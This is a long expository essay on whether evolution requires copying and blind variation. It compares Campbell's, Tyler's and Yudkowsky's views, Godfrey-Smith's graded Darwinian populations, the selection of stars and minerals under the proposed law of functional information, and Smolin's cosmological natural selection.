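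Campbell set out the idea more fully in 1974, in three theses that Tyler quotes in a series of blog posts headed by *Subfields of genetics* (2013). The first is that every genuine increase in knowledge, and every increase in the fit of a system to its environment, depends on blind variation and selective retention. The second is that many processes take shortcuts, but the shortcuts contain knowledge that blind variation and selection acquired earlier. The third is that each shortcut also includes some blind variation and selection, which replaces physical exploration or the deaths of unfit organisms. An engineer who tests a bridge in a simulation is taking such a shortcut. She uses equations that people learned through earlier trials, and she still has to try designs without being sure that they will work.

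A "blind" variation, in Campbell's sense, can be guided by knowledge, but no one can know in advance that it will be an improvement. He wrote that in going beyond what is already known, "one cannot but go blindly." Gary Cziko, whose book *Without Miracles* develops the idea, gives the example of a scientist looking for a new superconductor. She knows a lot about which substances are promising, so she doesn't choose ingredients at random, but her next mixture is still blind because she can't know beforehand that it will improve on the last one. Cziko compares her to someone feeling for a light switch in a dark room. Finding the wall reduces the search from three dimensions to two, and finding the molding that leads to the switch reduces it to one, but the person still has to grope along the molding to reach the switch.

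Tyler thinks this is an abuse of language. He argues that blindness means seeing nothing, but Campbell and Cziko use the word for anyone who fails to see at least one thing. Being unable to see the far side of the Moon doesn't make astronomers blind. Tyler would rather call scientists "not omniscient."

Tyler has a point about the word, but he accepts most of the substance. In *The limits of evolutionary theory* (2013), he writes that Campbell "nailed" the constraint on variation by making it depend on existing knowledge, including knowledge stored in genomes. The immune system, which Tyler mentions as a place where deliberate mutations occur, is a good example. Immune cells do concentrate mutations in their antibody genes, where changes are most likely to be useful, but each change arises without regard to whether the resulting antibody will bind to anything. Selection has accumulated the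 knowledge of where to mutate, and the search there is blind, as one would expect from Campbell's theses.

Campbell and Tyler disagree about cases where no blind search remains. Campbell requires blindness somewhere in the process that produced the knowledge, but Tyler doesn't require it at any stage. Suppose an engineer calculates the thickness of a beam from a formula she has every reason to trust, and the beam holds. For Campbell, this adds nothing to the fit between designs and the world beyond what earlier trials had already achieved. In Tyler's scheme it is an intelligent mutation, and if the design spreads, the population of beams has evolved.

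The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to applying Campbell's kind of argument to culture. He agrees that selection explains the complexity of the human brain, but he argues that the brain then becomes a second source of complex design. People craft cultural products through concentrated thought, not by accumulating copying errors, so in his view explaining those products requires no further evolutionary process. Tyler uses Campbell's third thesis to respond that thinking itself involves selection among ideas and that a growing brain involves competition among synapses, so the brain offers no alternative to variation and selection.

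Even if Tyler is right about the brain, Pinker's point holds for the population of cultural products. A designer may go through many bad ideas that never have to work, sell or reproduce. The one she builds can differ from its predecessor in many coordinated ways, so someone who studies only the finished products shouldn't expect to find a series of small, working intermediates. Campbell's thesis is about where knowledge ultimately comes from, and it gives little help in predicting how a set of designed objects will change.

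In 1976 Dawkins wrote that Darwinism was too big a theory to confine to the gene, and he proposed the "meme," a unit of culture that spreads from person to person by imitation. His 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism" argued that natural selection would explain adaptive complexity wherever life exists in the universe. Blackmore summarizes universal Darwinism as the principle that evolution must follow whenever something copies information with variation and selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also described natural selection as a substrate-neutral algorithm in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), meaning that its logic doesn't depend on the material, just as long division gives the same answer in ink or chalk.

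Substrate neutrality is compatible with the narrow view. Lewontin allowed selection among molecules, and most of Yudkowsky's seven conditions could in principle hold for software as easily as for DNA. Dawkins's principle also still requires copying. It extends evolution to new materials but not to new kinds of process, and Dawkins himself contrasted natural selection with a true watchmaker, who plans ahead.

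Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, who apply Darwinian ideas to economics, come closer to Tyler's view. Their "generalised Darwinism" holds that variation, inheritance and selection also apply to social institutions, and that human intention is compatible with Darwinian explanation. People plan, but we can still ask what caused their plans and why the results of some plans last. This answers the objection that the theory excludes deliberate action. But compatibility is a modest claim, because a theory can be compatible with foresight without predicting anything about what people with foresight will do.

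### How far the category reaches

Tyler thinks that the same theory covers living things, their products, drainage basins, spreading cracks and electrical discharges. In *The limits of evolutionary theory* he considers whether it should cover all change. He recognizes that a theory allowing any variation would predict nothing, because one could explain every change by saying "that's just a macromutation." The anthropologist Robert Aunger makes the same complaint about a version of memetics in which memes drive nearly every interesting aspect of human evolution.

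Tyler replies that emptiness is "not necessarily a fatal flaw." He compares the theory of all change to the principle, due to Alan Turing and others, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. He says people value that principle even though it also makes no concrete predictions. The comparison is generous to the theory of all change, because a physical process that no computer could simulate would refute the principle, while no change could refute a theory under which every change is evolution.

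He would prefer a version of the theory that evidence could refute. The usual way is to require random mutations, but he rejects that as unrealistic and instead uses Campbell's constraint that new variants can draw only on existing knowledge. Under this constraint, evolution can't happen too fast or too abruptly, so a working jet engine in a Bronze Age workshop, with no simpler engines before it, would count against the theory. He concedes, though, that it is hard to say what counts as existing knowledge. Without an independent measure of it, a defender could always infer from the engine that the smiths knew more than anyone supposed.

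His other definitions also broaden the theory. A population is "any collection of one or more entities," and selection is the production and elimination of entities. In the blog posts from late 2013, he proposes that biologists also drop the distinction between natural selection and genetic drift. He argues that the distinction depends on a notion of randomness he considers a philosophical quagmire, and that real cases fall on a continuum between the two. He would use the term "natural selection" for all births and deaths.

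That proposal counts the lightning that kills three red beetles as natural selection against redness. Tyler is right that chance and directional selection often occur together, but calling every birth and death selection leaves biologists without a word for the difference between them. Biologists use that difference to predict that drift matters most in small populations, while a trait that consistently helps its bearers should spread in large ones too.

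The theory does have a limit of sorts. Tyler suggests that it covers roughly the same systems as the thermodynamics of maximum entropy and is of little use for systems that are reversible on a large scale. A planet in an unchanging orbit around its star would presumably fall outside it. So the category excludes something, unlike "group" in Sartori's account, but it excludes very little.

### An exchange about prediction

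If "evolution" includes any variation and any selection, even deliberate design and deliberate choice, then no prediction will hold for all evolving systems. An online discussion in 2013 was about this problem. One participant said that there is no escape from evolution, by which they meant variation and selection, and that deliberate genetic selection is only a more complicated form of it. A skeptic answered that there are two ways to escape. Organisms could in theory make perfect replicas, which would leave selection nothing to act on, or they could build whatever new organisms they needed, with no resemblance to themselves.

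A defender of the wide term doubted that perfect copying is possible at any temperature above absolute zero. The skeptic replied that self-correcting systems could be unchanging for practical purposes. The defender also thought the skeptic was being too restrictive, because blind biological evolution and engineering seem to have an underlying connection even though they look different. The skeptic wanted to know which statements are true of both.

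The defender first proposed that the direction of change is generally predictable, and that its size often is too. When asked for details, the defender suggested that evolving things come to complement their environments more closely. Gazelles on a savannah should be able to digest savannah grass, escape from cheetahs and attract other gazelles. Similarly, internet memes reflect what internet users find interesting, and car designs reflect what buyers and designers want.

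The skeptic answered that this is true of anything with a history. A geologist can tell from a stone how rain shaped it, and an astronomer can tell from a nebula that a supernova produced it. The skeptic therefore thought the defender must have meant something more. The defender said that this was basically the whole idea, though a thing's present environment also indicates its likely future shape. The defender added that "record" might have been a better word than "complement."

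The defender gave up too much by accepting the change. A gazelle does more than record the presence of cheetahs. Its legs help it escape them, and gazelles that escape leave more offspring with similar legs. Rain smooths a stone, but the stone's smoothness doesn't produce more smooth stones. "Complement" at least suggested the kind of fit the gazelle has, and a claim about fit would have excluded the stone.

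But that claim needs more than variation and selection. Without inheritance, as in the earlier example where every brood averages 0.5, the population's average doesn't change. Designers can even reverse the direction of change. If they make every offspring in that example 0.10 lower than its parent, the transmission term of −0.10 outweighs the selection term of +0.05, and the average falls from 0.50 to 0.45. They could just as easily make it rise. The skeptic's claim is therefore correct for a definition that allows any variation and any selection, because such a definition doesn't determine even the direction of change.

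If inheritance is reliable and no bias in transmission opposes selection, the defender can still make the more limited prediction that the features which become common will be those that did well under whatever did the selecting. This applies to gazelles, and to cars if new models keep most of what made the old ones sell. But a designer who already knows what buyers want can also suit them with the first model, before anyone has rejected an alternative. That car still reflects what buyers want, but selection among cars explains none of the fit.

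### A framework without predictions of its own

A defender of the broad view can grant all this and reply that a general framework can organize specific theories without making predictions itself. Hodgson and Knudsen take roughly this position, since they think the general Darwinian principles need more specific explanations to supplement them. Tyler prefers a comparison with statistical mechanics, which describes large collections of particles whatever the particles are. He cites Fisher, who noticed in the 1930s that his own fundamental theorem of natural selection resembled the second law of thermodynamics. Both are statistical laws that require a property of a population to increase (fitness in the theorem, entropy in the second law), whatever the population's units are made of.

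Fisher's comparison helps the broad view less than Tyler supposes. In Harris's version of the theorem, mean fitness is guaranteed not to fall only if the transmission term is zero, and the broad view doesn't restrict that term. The broad view is more like the Price equation, which yields no predictions by itself but separates quantities that people might otherwise confuse.

Tyler's scheme can be useful in the same way. Someone studying an unfamiliar process can use it to ask where new variants come from, what determines which of them persist, and whether a mind is involved at either point. The answers help identify which specific theory to apply. If variants arise blindly and are copied faithfully, population genetics is a good place to start. If engineers produce the variants, it is more useful to know what the engineers want and how well they can predict. The framework fails only when someone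 skips these questions and draws a conclusion from the word "evolution" alone.

Tyler himself keeps the distinction that Yudkowsky wanted to protect. In *A New Kind of Evolution*, he calls evolution by random mutation a primitive type and contrasts it with the work of engineers, who can combine ideas from all over the planet in a single generation and evaluate designs under simulation. Elsewhere he compares design by intelligent agents with genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that search by random mutation, recombination and selection. He classes both as optimization but gives the advantage to the intelligent agent, who can run a genetic algorithm if that seems best and use other methods if it doesn't.

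This is close to Yudkowsky's own classification, in which optimization is the broad category and selection and design are different kinds within it. Tyler calls both kinds evolution, so he needs the phrase "a new kind" to mark the difference. His usage is consistent, but the important boundary between selection and design remains within his category. *The Selfish Machine* treats that boundary as a matter of degree, with a process becoming less typically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents.

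## The graded view: more and less Darwinian processes

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) proposed a set of scales for comparing how Darwinian different processes are. The book defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things with "the capacity to undergo evolution by natural selection." Godfrey-Smith starts from Lewontin's conditions but treats each of them, as well as reproduction, as a matter of degree. For example, when a herd of buffalo grows and then splits, one biologist may say that the herd has reproduced, while another may say that only the individual buffalo have.

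Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions are *minimal* Darwinian populations. Some of them are also *paradigm* populations, which have whatever else selection needs to produce new and complex adaptations. *Marginal* populations almost meet the conditions. *The Selfish Machine* gives the example of empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly have offspring.

Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) debated the framework with its author in a symposium also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the cells of a worker ant as an example of a population that is clearly but only minimally Darwinian. The cells divide, daughter cells resemble their parent, and mutations make some divide faster than others, but there is very little they could evolve into.

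Dennett praises Godfrey-Smith for being a Darwinian about Darwinism. Since Darwin, biologists have stopped looking for an essence that every member of a species must share. Therapsids, the animals that link early reptiles to mammals, were as real as either group, and what we call them matters little. Dennett thinks we should treat partly Darwinian processes the same way. He would rather ask which Darwinian features viruses share with bacteria and with us than whether viruses are alive.

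### The dimensions of a Darwinian space

Godfrey-Smith imagines scoring a population from zero to one on each of several properties. Each property is a dimension of an abstract space, and paradigm populations lie near the corner where the scores are high. Most of the properties are hard to measure, but David Queller, the biologist in the symposium, accepts this because he thinks the scores are mainly an aid to thinking.

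**Fidelity of inheritance (H)** is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, adaptations disappear faster than selection can build them. Suppose a rare variant gives its bearers 1.03 times as many offspring as others, but only a fraction Q of those offspring inherit it. Its share of the population is multiplied by about 1.03 × Q each generation, so it spreads only if Q exceeds 1/1.03, or about 97 percent. Fidelity can also be too high, because perfect copying produces no new variants.

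**Abundance of variation (V)** is the supply of differences for selection to act on. Queller applies the framework to genes, treating each variable site in the genome as a separate population of competing alleles. A site where everyone has the same allele scores zero, but its alleles can become a good Darwinian population as soon as a mutation occurs there.

**Competitive interaction (α)** is the extent to which one individual's reproduction reduces that of others. In Sterelny's example, possums on two hills in Canberra rarely meet because part of the city lies between them, so an improvement on one hill does little to displace possums on the other. Lewontin's well-fed bacteria show that selection can change the proportions of types without such competition, so a low α needn't disqualify a population. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends reproductive competition as a core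 attribute of paradigm populations but argues that they also need something more, based partly on the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability.

**Continuity (C)** is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map where each possible design has a location and the height at that location is the design's fitness. On a smooth landscape, similar designs have similar fitness. If slightly sharper vision is always slightly more useful, a population can evolve from a simple eye to a complex one in small steps. On a rugged landscape, the designs between the starting point and a better design may be less fit than the starting point, in which case selection removes them and the population gets stuck.

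**Dependence on intrinsic features (S)** is the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on individuals' own features rather than their surroundings. If lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other has a large family, S is low. Location can also affect success, and it can run in families, since possums often live near their birthplace. Selection for location can gradually move a population into safer areas, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it can do little else.

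Sterelny objects that living behind a well-sited dam is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver, yet dams and lodges presumably evolved because beavers with better ones left more offspring. He suggests that the important question is why offspring resemble their parents. If young beavers build good dams because they inherited a tendency to do so, selection can improve the dams over many generations, but if young possums are safe only because they were born in a safe place, selection has nothing to improve. Sterelny's version seems better because it explains both cases, although the two versions usually agree.

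Three further dimensions concern how things made of many parts reproduce:

- **Bottleneck (B)** is how far each new individual starts from something small, ideally a single cell. A mutation in a fertilized egg reaches every cell of the body and can change the whole design. A mutation in one cell of a large cutting may affect only a patch of the new plant.
- **Reproductive specialization (G)** is how far some parts reproduce on behalf of the whole, as egg and sperm cells do. Without it, parts have more opportunity to reproduce at the expense of the whole.
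- **Integration (I)** is how far the parts depend on each other and work as a unit. If it is very low, there is hardly a whole for selection to improve.

### An aspen grove, a human body and a virus

Hundreds of quaking aspens that look separate may be growing from one root system. Such a grove scores low on all three reproductive dimensions because new trunks grow from the roots without passing through a single-cell stage, each trunk can produce its own seeds, and the trunks function largely independently. Humans score high on all three. An oak is in between because it begins as a fertilized egg and is well integrated, but every branch makes its own pollen and ovules.

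Some botanists avoid these degrees by counting only genetically distinct individuals. On their view, the whole grove is a single plant that has grown. The biologist Daniel Janzen applied the same rule to dandelions, which can make seeds asexually, and described all the plants from one fertilization as a very large tree with no trunk. Godfrey-Smith replies that a bacterium dividing without mutation would then not have reproduced, although bacteria clearly evolve. If strawberry runners grow into slightly different plants, and those plants pass on their differences through their own runners, selection can act on them whether we call the process growth or reproduction.

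Organisms are also less genetically uniform than the genetic rule requires. Human cells contain about 6 billion DNA bases. With 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per base in each division, a daughter cell differs from its mother cell by an average of 1.8 mutations. Two cells in the same body whose last common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago are separated by 80 divisions, so they should differ by about 144 mutations.

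The cells of a human body therefore form a Darwinian population, with faithful inheritance and plenty of variation. But S is low, because a cell's chance of contributing to the next generation depends mostly on whether its lineage began in the right part of the embryo to produce eggs or sperm. Competition is also weaker than it was among our single-celled ancestors. Godfrey-Smith calls such movement away from the paradigm corner *de-Darwinizing*. Cancer partly reverses it, because cancerous cells compete with their neighbors again.

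Retroviruses such as HIV evolve in a way close to the paradigm but reproduce unusually. The virus causes a cell to copy the viral genes into the cell's DNA, and the cell then builds new virus particles from its own materials. The parent virus determines the form of its offspring but normally contributes none of their matter. Godfrey-Smith therefore rejects the philosopher James Griesemer's proposal that offspring must be made from parts of their parents. Godfrey-Smith is less sure about prions, because a prion changes the shape of an existing protein, which is close to the boundary between making a new thing and altering an old one.

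### Intelligence, large changes and tangled lineages

None of these dimensions measures whether anyone guides the process. But the framework is easy to extend, and Godfrey-Smith put a blank version of his diagram online for others to label. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich add three dimensions in *The Selfish Machine*.

They consider *directedness by intelligent agents* the most important. Like Tyler, they separate guided variation from guided selection. They think guided selection usually matters more, because a breeder who relies on random mutations still decides which traits spread. The more that intelligent agents direct either one, the less Darwinian they consider the process.

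Another added dimension is *the scale of each change*. Organisms mostly evolve through small variations and recombinations, though a single mutation can occasionally produce a change as large as an extra limb. The usual reason, which Sterelny gives, is that a large undirected change will almost certainly make an organism worse. Aircraft engineers can make larger changes because they understand enough physics to predict many of the effects. Large successful changes are therefore much more likely when someone directs the variation.

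The remaining addition is *the mixing of lineages*. In a paradigm population, traits pass only from parents to offspring, so the family tree keeps branching. Companies also copy their competitors, and a new product may combine ideas from several older ones. Mixing makes it harder to predict a thing's features from its ancestry, but it doesn't always weaken selection. Bacteria exchange genes across species, and antibiotic resistance spreads quickly partly for that reason. Boudry and Friederich's claim that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled therefore seems too strong. Mixing needs its own dimension because, as in bacteria, it can happen without an intelligent agent.

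Dennett used a similar space for human culture. He put ideas and habits that people copy without much thought in one corner, and those that people understand and deliberately design in the opposite corner. He borrowed the term "de-Darwinizing" for movement from the first corner to the second.

### What a scale can settle

Grading processes as more or less Darwinian resolves some of the dispute. Boudry and Friederich call the question of whether selective breeding counts as natural selection "merely verbal". Yudkowsky and Tyler could agree that a new car model involves directed variation, large changes and borrowed ideas, yet use the word "evolution" differently. They would still need to decide which conclusions from biology apply to cars. It is a mistake to use Lewontin's conditions to show that something evolves and then expect a result that depends on blind selection. Boudry and Friederich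 object to a prediction about AI systems on these grounds.

A population's place in the space is also an imperfect guide to whether it has complex adaptations. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants defend the tree. Sterelny points out that these tree-and-ant combinations are intricately adapted even though they barely qualify as a Darwinian population. The acacias and ants reproduce separately, so a tree with its ants does not produce another tree with ants. Godfrey-Smith answers that each species is a Darwinian population and that the two evolved in response to each other. He accepts that his framework needs a separate category for such explanations. The reply works, but it means that a low score doesn't rule out complex adaptation, which may have come from selection in other populations.

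A more basic objection is that without thresholds, anything can be called "somewhat evolutionary," since a rumor, a star and a committee all have some location in the space. Dennett saw this danger and welcomed Godfrey-Smith's wish to set limits, so that the approach would not "dissolve into pluralistic mush." The dimensions also have no common unit. If one population has better inheritance and another has a smoother fitness landscape, the framework does not determine which is more Darwinian overall. The comparison is clear only when one population scores at least as high as the other on every relevant dimension.

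The best reply is to drop the overall verdict and ask what a particular inference requires. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Darwinism and cultural change*, similarly holds that the relevant pattern of explanation depends on how finely one analyzes a process and what one wants to explain. The expectations that biologists bring to evolved things depend on different dimensions:

| Expectation | What it depends on |
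|---|---|
| Small improvements accumulate into complex features | Faithful inheritance and a smooth fitness landscape |
| Intermediate versions all worked | Variation that no one directs |
| A new feature stays in the lineage where it arose | Little mixing between lineages |
| Features help their bearers survive unaided | No breeder or designer selecting for other purposes |

Even on the graded view, specific inferences have thresholds. The variant with a 3 percent advantage needed about 97 percent fidelity, and a larger advantage would have required less. No one has comparable numbers for most of the other dimensions, so the table is more useful for identifying doubtful inferences than for proving sound ones. Calling a rumor "somewhat evolutionary" does not by itself justify any of these expectations.

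One of the two remaining disagreements between the narrow, broad and graded views is whether evolution requires copying. Yudkowsky's narrow view requires it, Tyler's broad view does not, and supporters of the graded view are divided. Dennett wants a dimension that runs from replication to mere persistence, because he thinks chemical networks that lasted or grew helped prepare the way for life before anything could replicate. Godfrey-Smith agrees that things that persist can change in useful ways, but he considers this a weaker source of novelty and does not count things that never reproduce as units of selection.

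The other disagreement is about whether designed variation changes what we may infer. Yudkowsky and Tyler both think it does, though only Yudkowsky would give up the word. On the graded view, design undermines some expectations and leaves others intact, so we have to check each one separately.

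## Stars, minerals and universes: is selection without copying evolution?

Stars are a good test of whether evolution requires copying, because they differ in how long they last but don't copy themselves. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in the sky when astronomers look, so the stars they see are to some extent a selected group. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that stars evolve, because an accident that makes one star burn longer doesn't make future stars burn longer. He therefore doesn't expect astrophysicists to find complex structures inside stars that look designed to keep them burning. Such structures would take far more selection than what he calls "a once-off winnowing." Selection that removes some members of a set without copying the others is survival-only selection.

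### What winnowing does to stars

Suppose half of a group of 100 stars are long-lived, and half of the others die during some period. That leaves 75 stars, of which 50 are long-lived, so the long-lived share rises from 50 to 67 percent. If a surviving star counts as its own offspring, the Price equation gives a selection term of +0.17, more than three times as large as in the earlier example with 2.2 and 1.8 offspring. The transmission term is zero because the surviving stars' trait values don't change.

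But new stars form at the old ratio. If 25 of them replace the dead, about half will be long-lived, and the overall share will fall to 62.5 percent. If the replacements were copies of the survivors, two thirds would be long-lived and the share would stay at 67 percent. Even without copying, the long-lived share can rise a long way over many periods because old stars accumulate. But each new batch is still half long-lived, and no star lasts longer than the kinds that gas clouds already produce.

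Stars pass on elements they make to later stars, but this does not make new stars resemble the ones that lasted. The gas from many stars mixes before new stars form, and much of the heavier material comes from stars that exploded.

The amount of selection is also limited. Choosing between two equally likely alternatives takes one bit of information, so picking the best of a million stars provides log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A mechanism that takes 300 bits to specify would turn up by chance about once in 2³⁰⁰ tries, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Most gas clouds never become stars, so one could say that stars have passed an earlier round of selection. If only one cloud in a million succeeded, that round would add another 20 bits, but it too would happen only once.

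The ceiling remains even if the improvements are made one at a time. Suppose a million objects change at random, and each change has a one in ten chance of improving the object and otherwise destroys it. About 100,000 objects survive the first change and 10,000 the second. After six changes one object is left, and it will probably not survive a seventh. Six choices of one in ten again come to about 20 bits. If the survivors copied themselves back up to a million after every change, the population could continue through a hundred improvements, because harmful changes would destroy only some of the copies and the rest would keep the earlier improvements.

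This limit applies only when bad changes are fatal. A lasting thing that can undo its failures and keep its successes can go on improving without copies, as a person does when learning a skill. A star has no way to do this for features that would make it burn longer.

### A proposed law of increasing functional information

Some scientists think that biologists have made too much of copying. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, argue that Darwinian natural selection is one case of a more general process that also operates in stars and minerals. Their precedent is Newton's law of gravitation. In their view, all evolving systems share three characteristics:

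1. They consist of many parts that can combine in an enormous number of ways.
2. Some process keeps generating new combinations.
3. Some combinations are more likely to persist, because of their stability or another advantage.

Atomic nuclei meet this description. Stars begin mostly as hydrogen and helium, and fusion in the larger ones produces carbon, magnesium and other elements in stages. Exploding stars and collisions between neutron stars help produce the remaining elements, with about 2,000 isotopes. Minerals have a similar history. About 20 kinds condensed from the gas around aging stars, and geologists have since identified more than 5,900 on Earth. New minerals often form through changes to earlier ones, so some can appear only after others have.

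Wong and colleagues distinguish three sources of selection. The first is static persistence. A mineral that formed under high pressure deep in the Earth can last at the surface because its atoms would need extra energy to rearrange. The second is dynamic persistence, in which a process continues while its materials change. A hurricane continually draws in new air, and a star keeps burning as its composition changes. The third is selection for novelty, which favors systems that can keep developing new functions.

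To measure what selection achieves, they use an idea that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. Suppose we want a strand of RNA that binds to a particular molecule. If many strands of the same length bind equally well, it takes little information to specify one that works. If hardly any do, it takes a lot. The functional information for a degree of function Eₓ is:

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

where F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least that well. If one strand in 1,000 qualifies, the functional information is about 10 bits. For a strand of ten nucleotides (the building blocks of RNA), the maximum is log₂(4¹⁰), or 20 bits, almost the same as for picking one star from a million.

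The proposed law is that functional information increases whenever selection for some function acts on many different configurations. The law holds for the stars in the example if the function is lasting a long time and we average over the stars that exist. Half of the possible stars are long-lived, so a long-lived star has one bit of functional information, and a short-lived star has none. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.67 bits when the short-lived stars start to die, but it can never exceed one bit unless some process produces a kind of star that lasts even longer.

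Wong and colleagues accept a limit of this sort, writing that nonliving examples "seem bounded" while biological evolution appears open-ended. They also acknowledge that stars, unlike living things, don't increase their own functional information, because they don't record and use information about their surroundings. None of this contradicts Yudkowsky's prediction about the insides of stars. The two sides mainly disagree about whether stars and organisms have enough in common to justify a shared law.

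### Objections to the law

One difficulty with the formula is that functional information can increase not only because selection requires a higher degree of function, but also because the number of possible configurations grows. If one configuration in 1,000 works, and another 1,000 become possible that don't work, the fraction falls to one in 2,000 and functional information rises by one bit, even though nothing has improved and nothing need have survived or perished. Wong and colleagues list both causes and treat the second as a normal part of evolution, since new temperatures, pressures and chemical mixtures make new minerals possible. These new conditions explain much of the increase from 20 minerals to 5,900, while selection alone can only remove minerals.

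The geneticist Michael Lynch makes a similar complaint about the law and about assembly theory, another attempt to measure complexity. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he accuses researchers from outside biology of ignoring a century of evolutionary theory. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes his criticisms at length in a blog post, *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025). Lynch writes that the inventors of these measures fail to distinguish mutation from selection, and he denies that complexity is a goal of natural selection. Many parasites have evolved simpler genomes, and Coyne adds that tapeworms have lost their digestive system. Lynch attributes the extra complexity of some lineages, including ours, to strong genetic drift, which makes selection less efficient at removing needless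 complications.

Lynch's evidence is about organisms, so it doesn't directly concern stars or minerals. Wong and colleagues had also anticipated that organisms could become simpler. In their account, functions that are not under selection may decline, and an organism that loses some functions may still gain functional information for the one that selection favors. Tapeworms are therefore consistent with their law, but the law doesn't predict whether a lineage will become simpler or more complex. It makes a definite prediction only for a function that someone has specified in advance.

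Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, also rejected the idea of a general trend. Root-Bernstein considered Wong, Bartlett and colleagues' use of "selection for" inconsistent with evolutionary biology. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024), they call this objection a matter of semantics, since they don't suppose that any agent drives nature toward a goal. Their answer seems fair for stable minerals, because stability does cause a mineral to last. But whether anything inherits that stability is not only a semantic question.

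Sara Walker, who helped devise assembly theory, doubts that anyone can test the law. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), she asks what an experiment would look for and how to control it. Robert Hazen, who co-proposed the law, concedes that no one can calculate the functional information of most physical objects, even in principle. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions are also too complicated to calculate, though approximations are good enough to steer spacecraft through it. Engineers can check those approximations against where the asteroids go, but no one has a comparable estimate for the functional information of a star.

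In laboratory experiments, Szostak isolated the RNA strands that bound best to a target, mutated them slightly, and repeated the process. Their functional information rose toward the theoretical maximum. In 2007 he and Hazen found a similar increase in a computer simulation of mutating algorithms. Both results support the law for things that evolve by mutation. They are weak evidence about stars, because each round started from altered versions of the most successful ones from the previous round, and stars have no such process.

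Wong and colleagues propose a test without organisms on Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere and releases hydrogen, some of which seems to disappear at the surface. They suggest that another product, acetylene, forms sheets of carbon called graphene on the surface. Graphene holds hydrogen well, and the stored hydrogen could react to make new methane, which would help the atmosphere last. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for the graphene. Chemists have already grown graphene from acetylene, so finding it on Titan would not show that selection had favored it for storing hydrogen. That would also require evidence that the graphene keeps the methane cycle going. An existing layer can be a template for further layers, so even this example may involve some multiplication, though not yet heritable differences between kinds of graphene.

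### Persistence in living systems

Within biology, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) defend a more modest version of Wong and colleagues' proposal in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. They apply it to tumors, films of bacteria and ecological communities, which can last for different lengths of time without producing offspring of their own. They describe selection for function as a way of interpreting such systems and deny that it is a new evolutionary process.

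They include these cases partly because they use a wider notion of heredity, citing the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat. On this view, heredity is a correlation between successive instances of a system, whether or not one instance reproduces to make the next. A film of bacteria today resembles the same film yesterday, so persistence provides some continuity. But Thomas and colleagues add that this is not inheritance in the Darwinian sense. A film that happens to be well organized may last longer, but when bacteria come together again to form a new film, it need not have the same organization.

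They conclude that persistence leads to cumulative change only in some cases, particularly when it goes along with growth or reproduction at some level. Without growth or reproduction, new configurations keep arising and the fragile ones disappear. The survivors will be more durable than a random sample, as with the stars, but the process doesn't steadily build on earlier successes.

The biological examples can't show what survival alone achieves, because their parts reproduce. Cells in a tumor divide and pass on mutations, so ordinary natural selection among them may produce an organization that helps the tumor persist. An observer who looked only at the tumor as a whole, which has no offspring, could wrongly attribute that organization to survival alone.

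The origin of life is a better case, because copying had to start somewhere. Thomas and colleagues, like Dennett, suggest that durable chemical networks could have prepared the way for replication. This is compatible with Lewontin's view that molecules without heredity cannot undergo natural selection, if the more stable chemicals simply lasted longer and so gave a self-copying system more chances to arise. Once the molecules in a group could catalyze one another's formation, stability mattered less, because a short-lived molecule could be replaced before the group fell apart.

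Another limit applies to the whole Earth. According to the Gaia hypothesis, living things and their environment regulate themselves as a single system, and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle has tried to explain this in Darwinian terms. Thomas and colleagues cite his work as related to theirs but say that their framework doesn't suit a unique entity such as the biosphere. Their table nevertheless lists Gaia among the systems the framework includes. The restriction in the text is sounder, because this kind of selection needs a set of rivals from which the less durable disappear, and there is only one biosphere. Its survival so far might reflect self-regulation, but it might also be luck, and we could observe it only if it had survived.

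### Universes with offspring

The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that universes, unlike Wong's stars, reproduce. His hypothesis, cosmological natural selection, concerns the constants of physics, such as the strengths of the forces. As he summarizes it in *Temporal naturalism* (2013), a universe reproduces when matter collapsing into a black hole "bounces" and becomes a new region of space and time, with slightly different constants.

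No one has observed either step. But if both occur, universes vary, inherit traits from their parents and reproduce at different rates, since those with more black holes have more offspring. Suppose one kind of universe leaves 11 offspring and another leaves 10, and that daughters closely resemble their parents. If the two kinds start out equally common, the first will be about 14,000 times as common after 100 generations (1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800). If the constants were instead drawn afresh at every bounce, the two kinds would remain equally common in each new generation. As with stars, differences in success would then have no effect on what forms next.

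Smolin infers that a typical universe should have constants near a local peak of black-hole production, so small changes to them would usually reduce the number of black holes. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024), which builds on his idea, states that the hypothesis would be falsified if someone showed that different constants would produce more black holes. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin also writes that the hypothesis makes a few predictions that present observations could refute.

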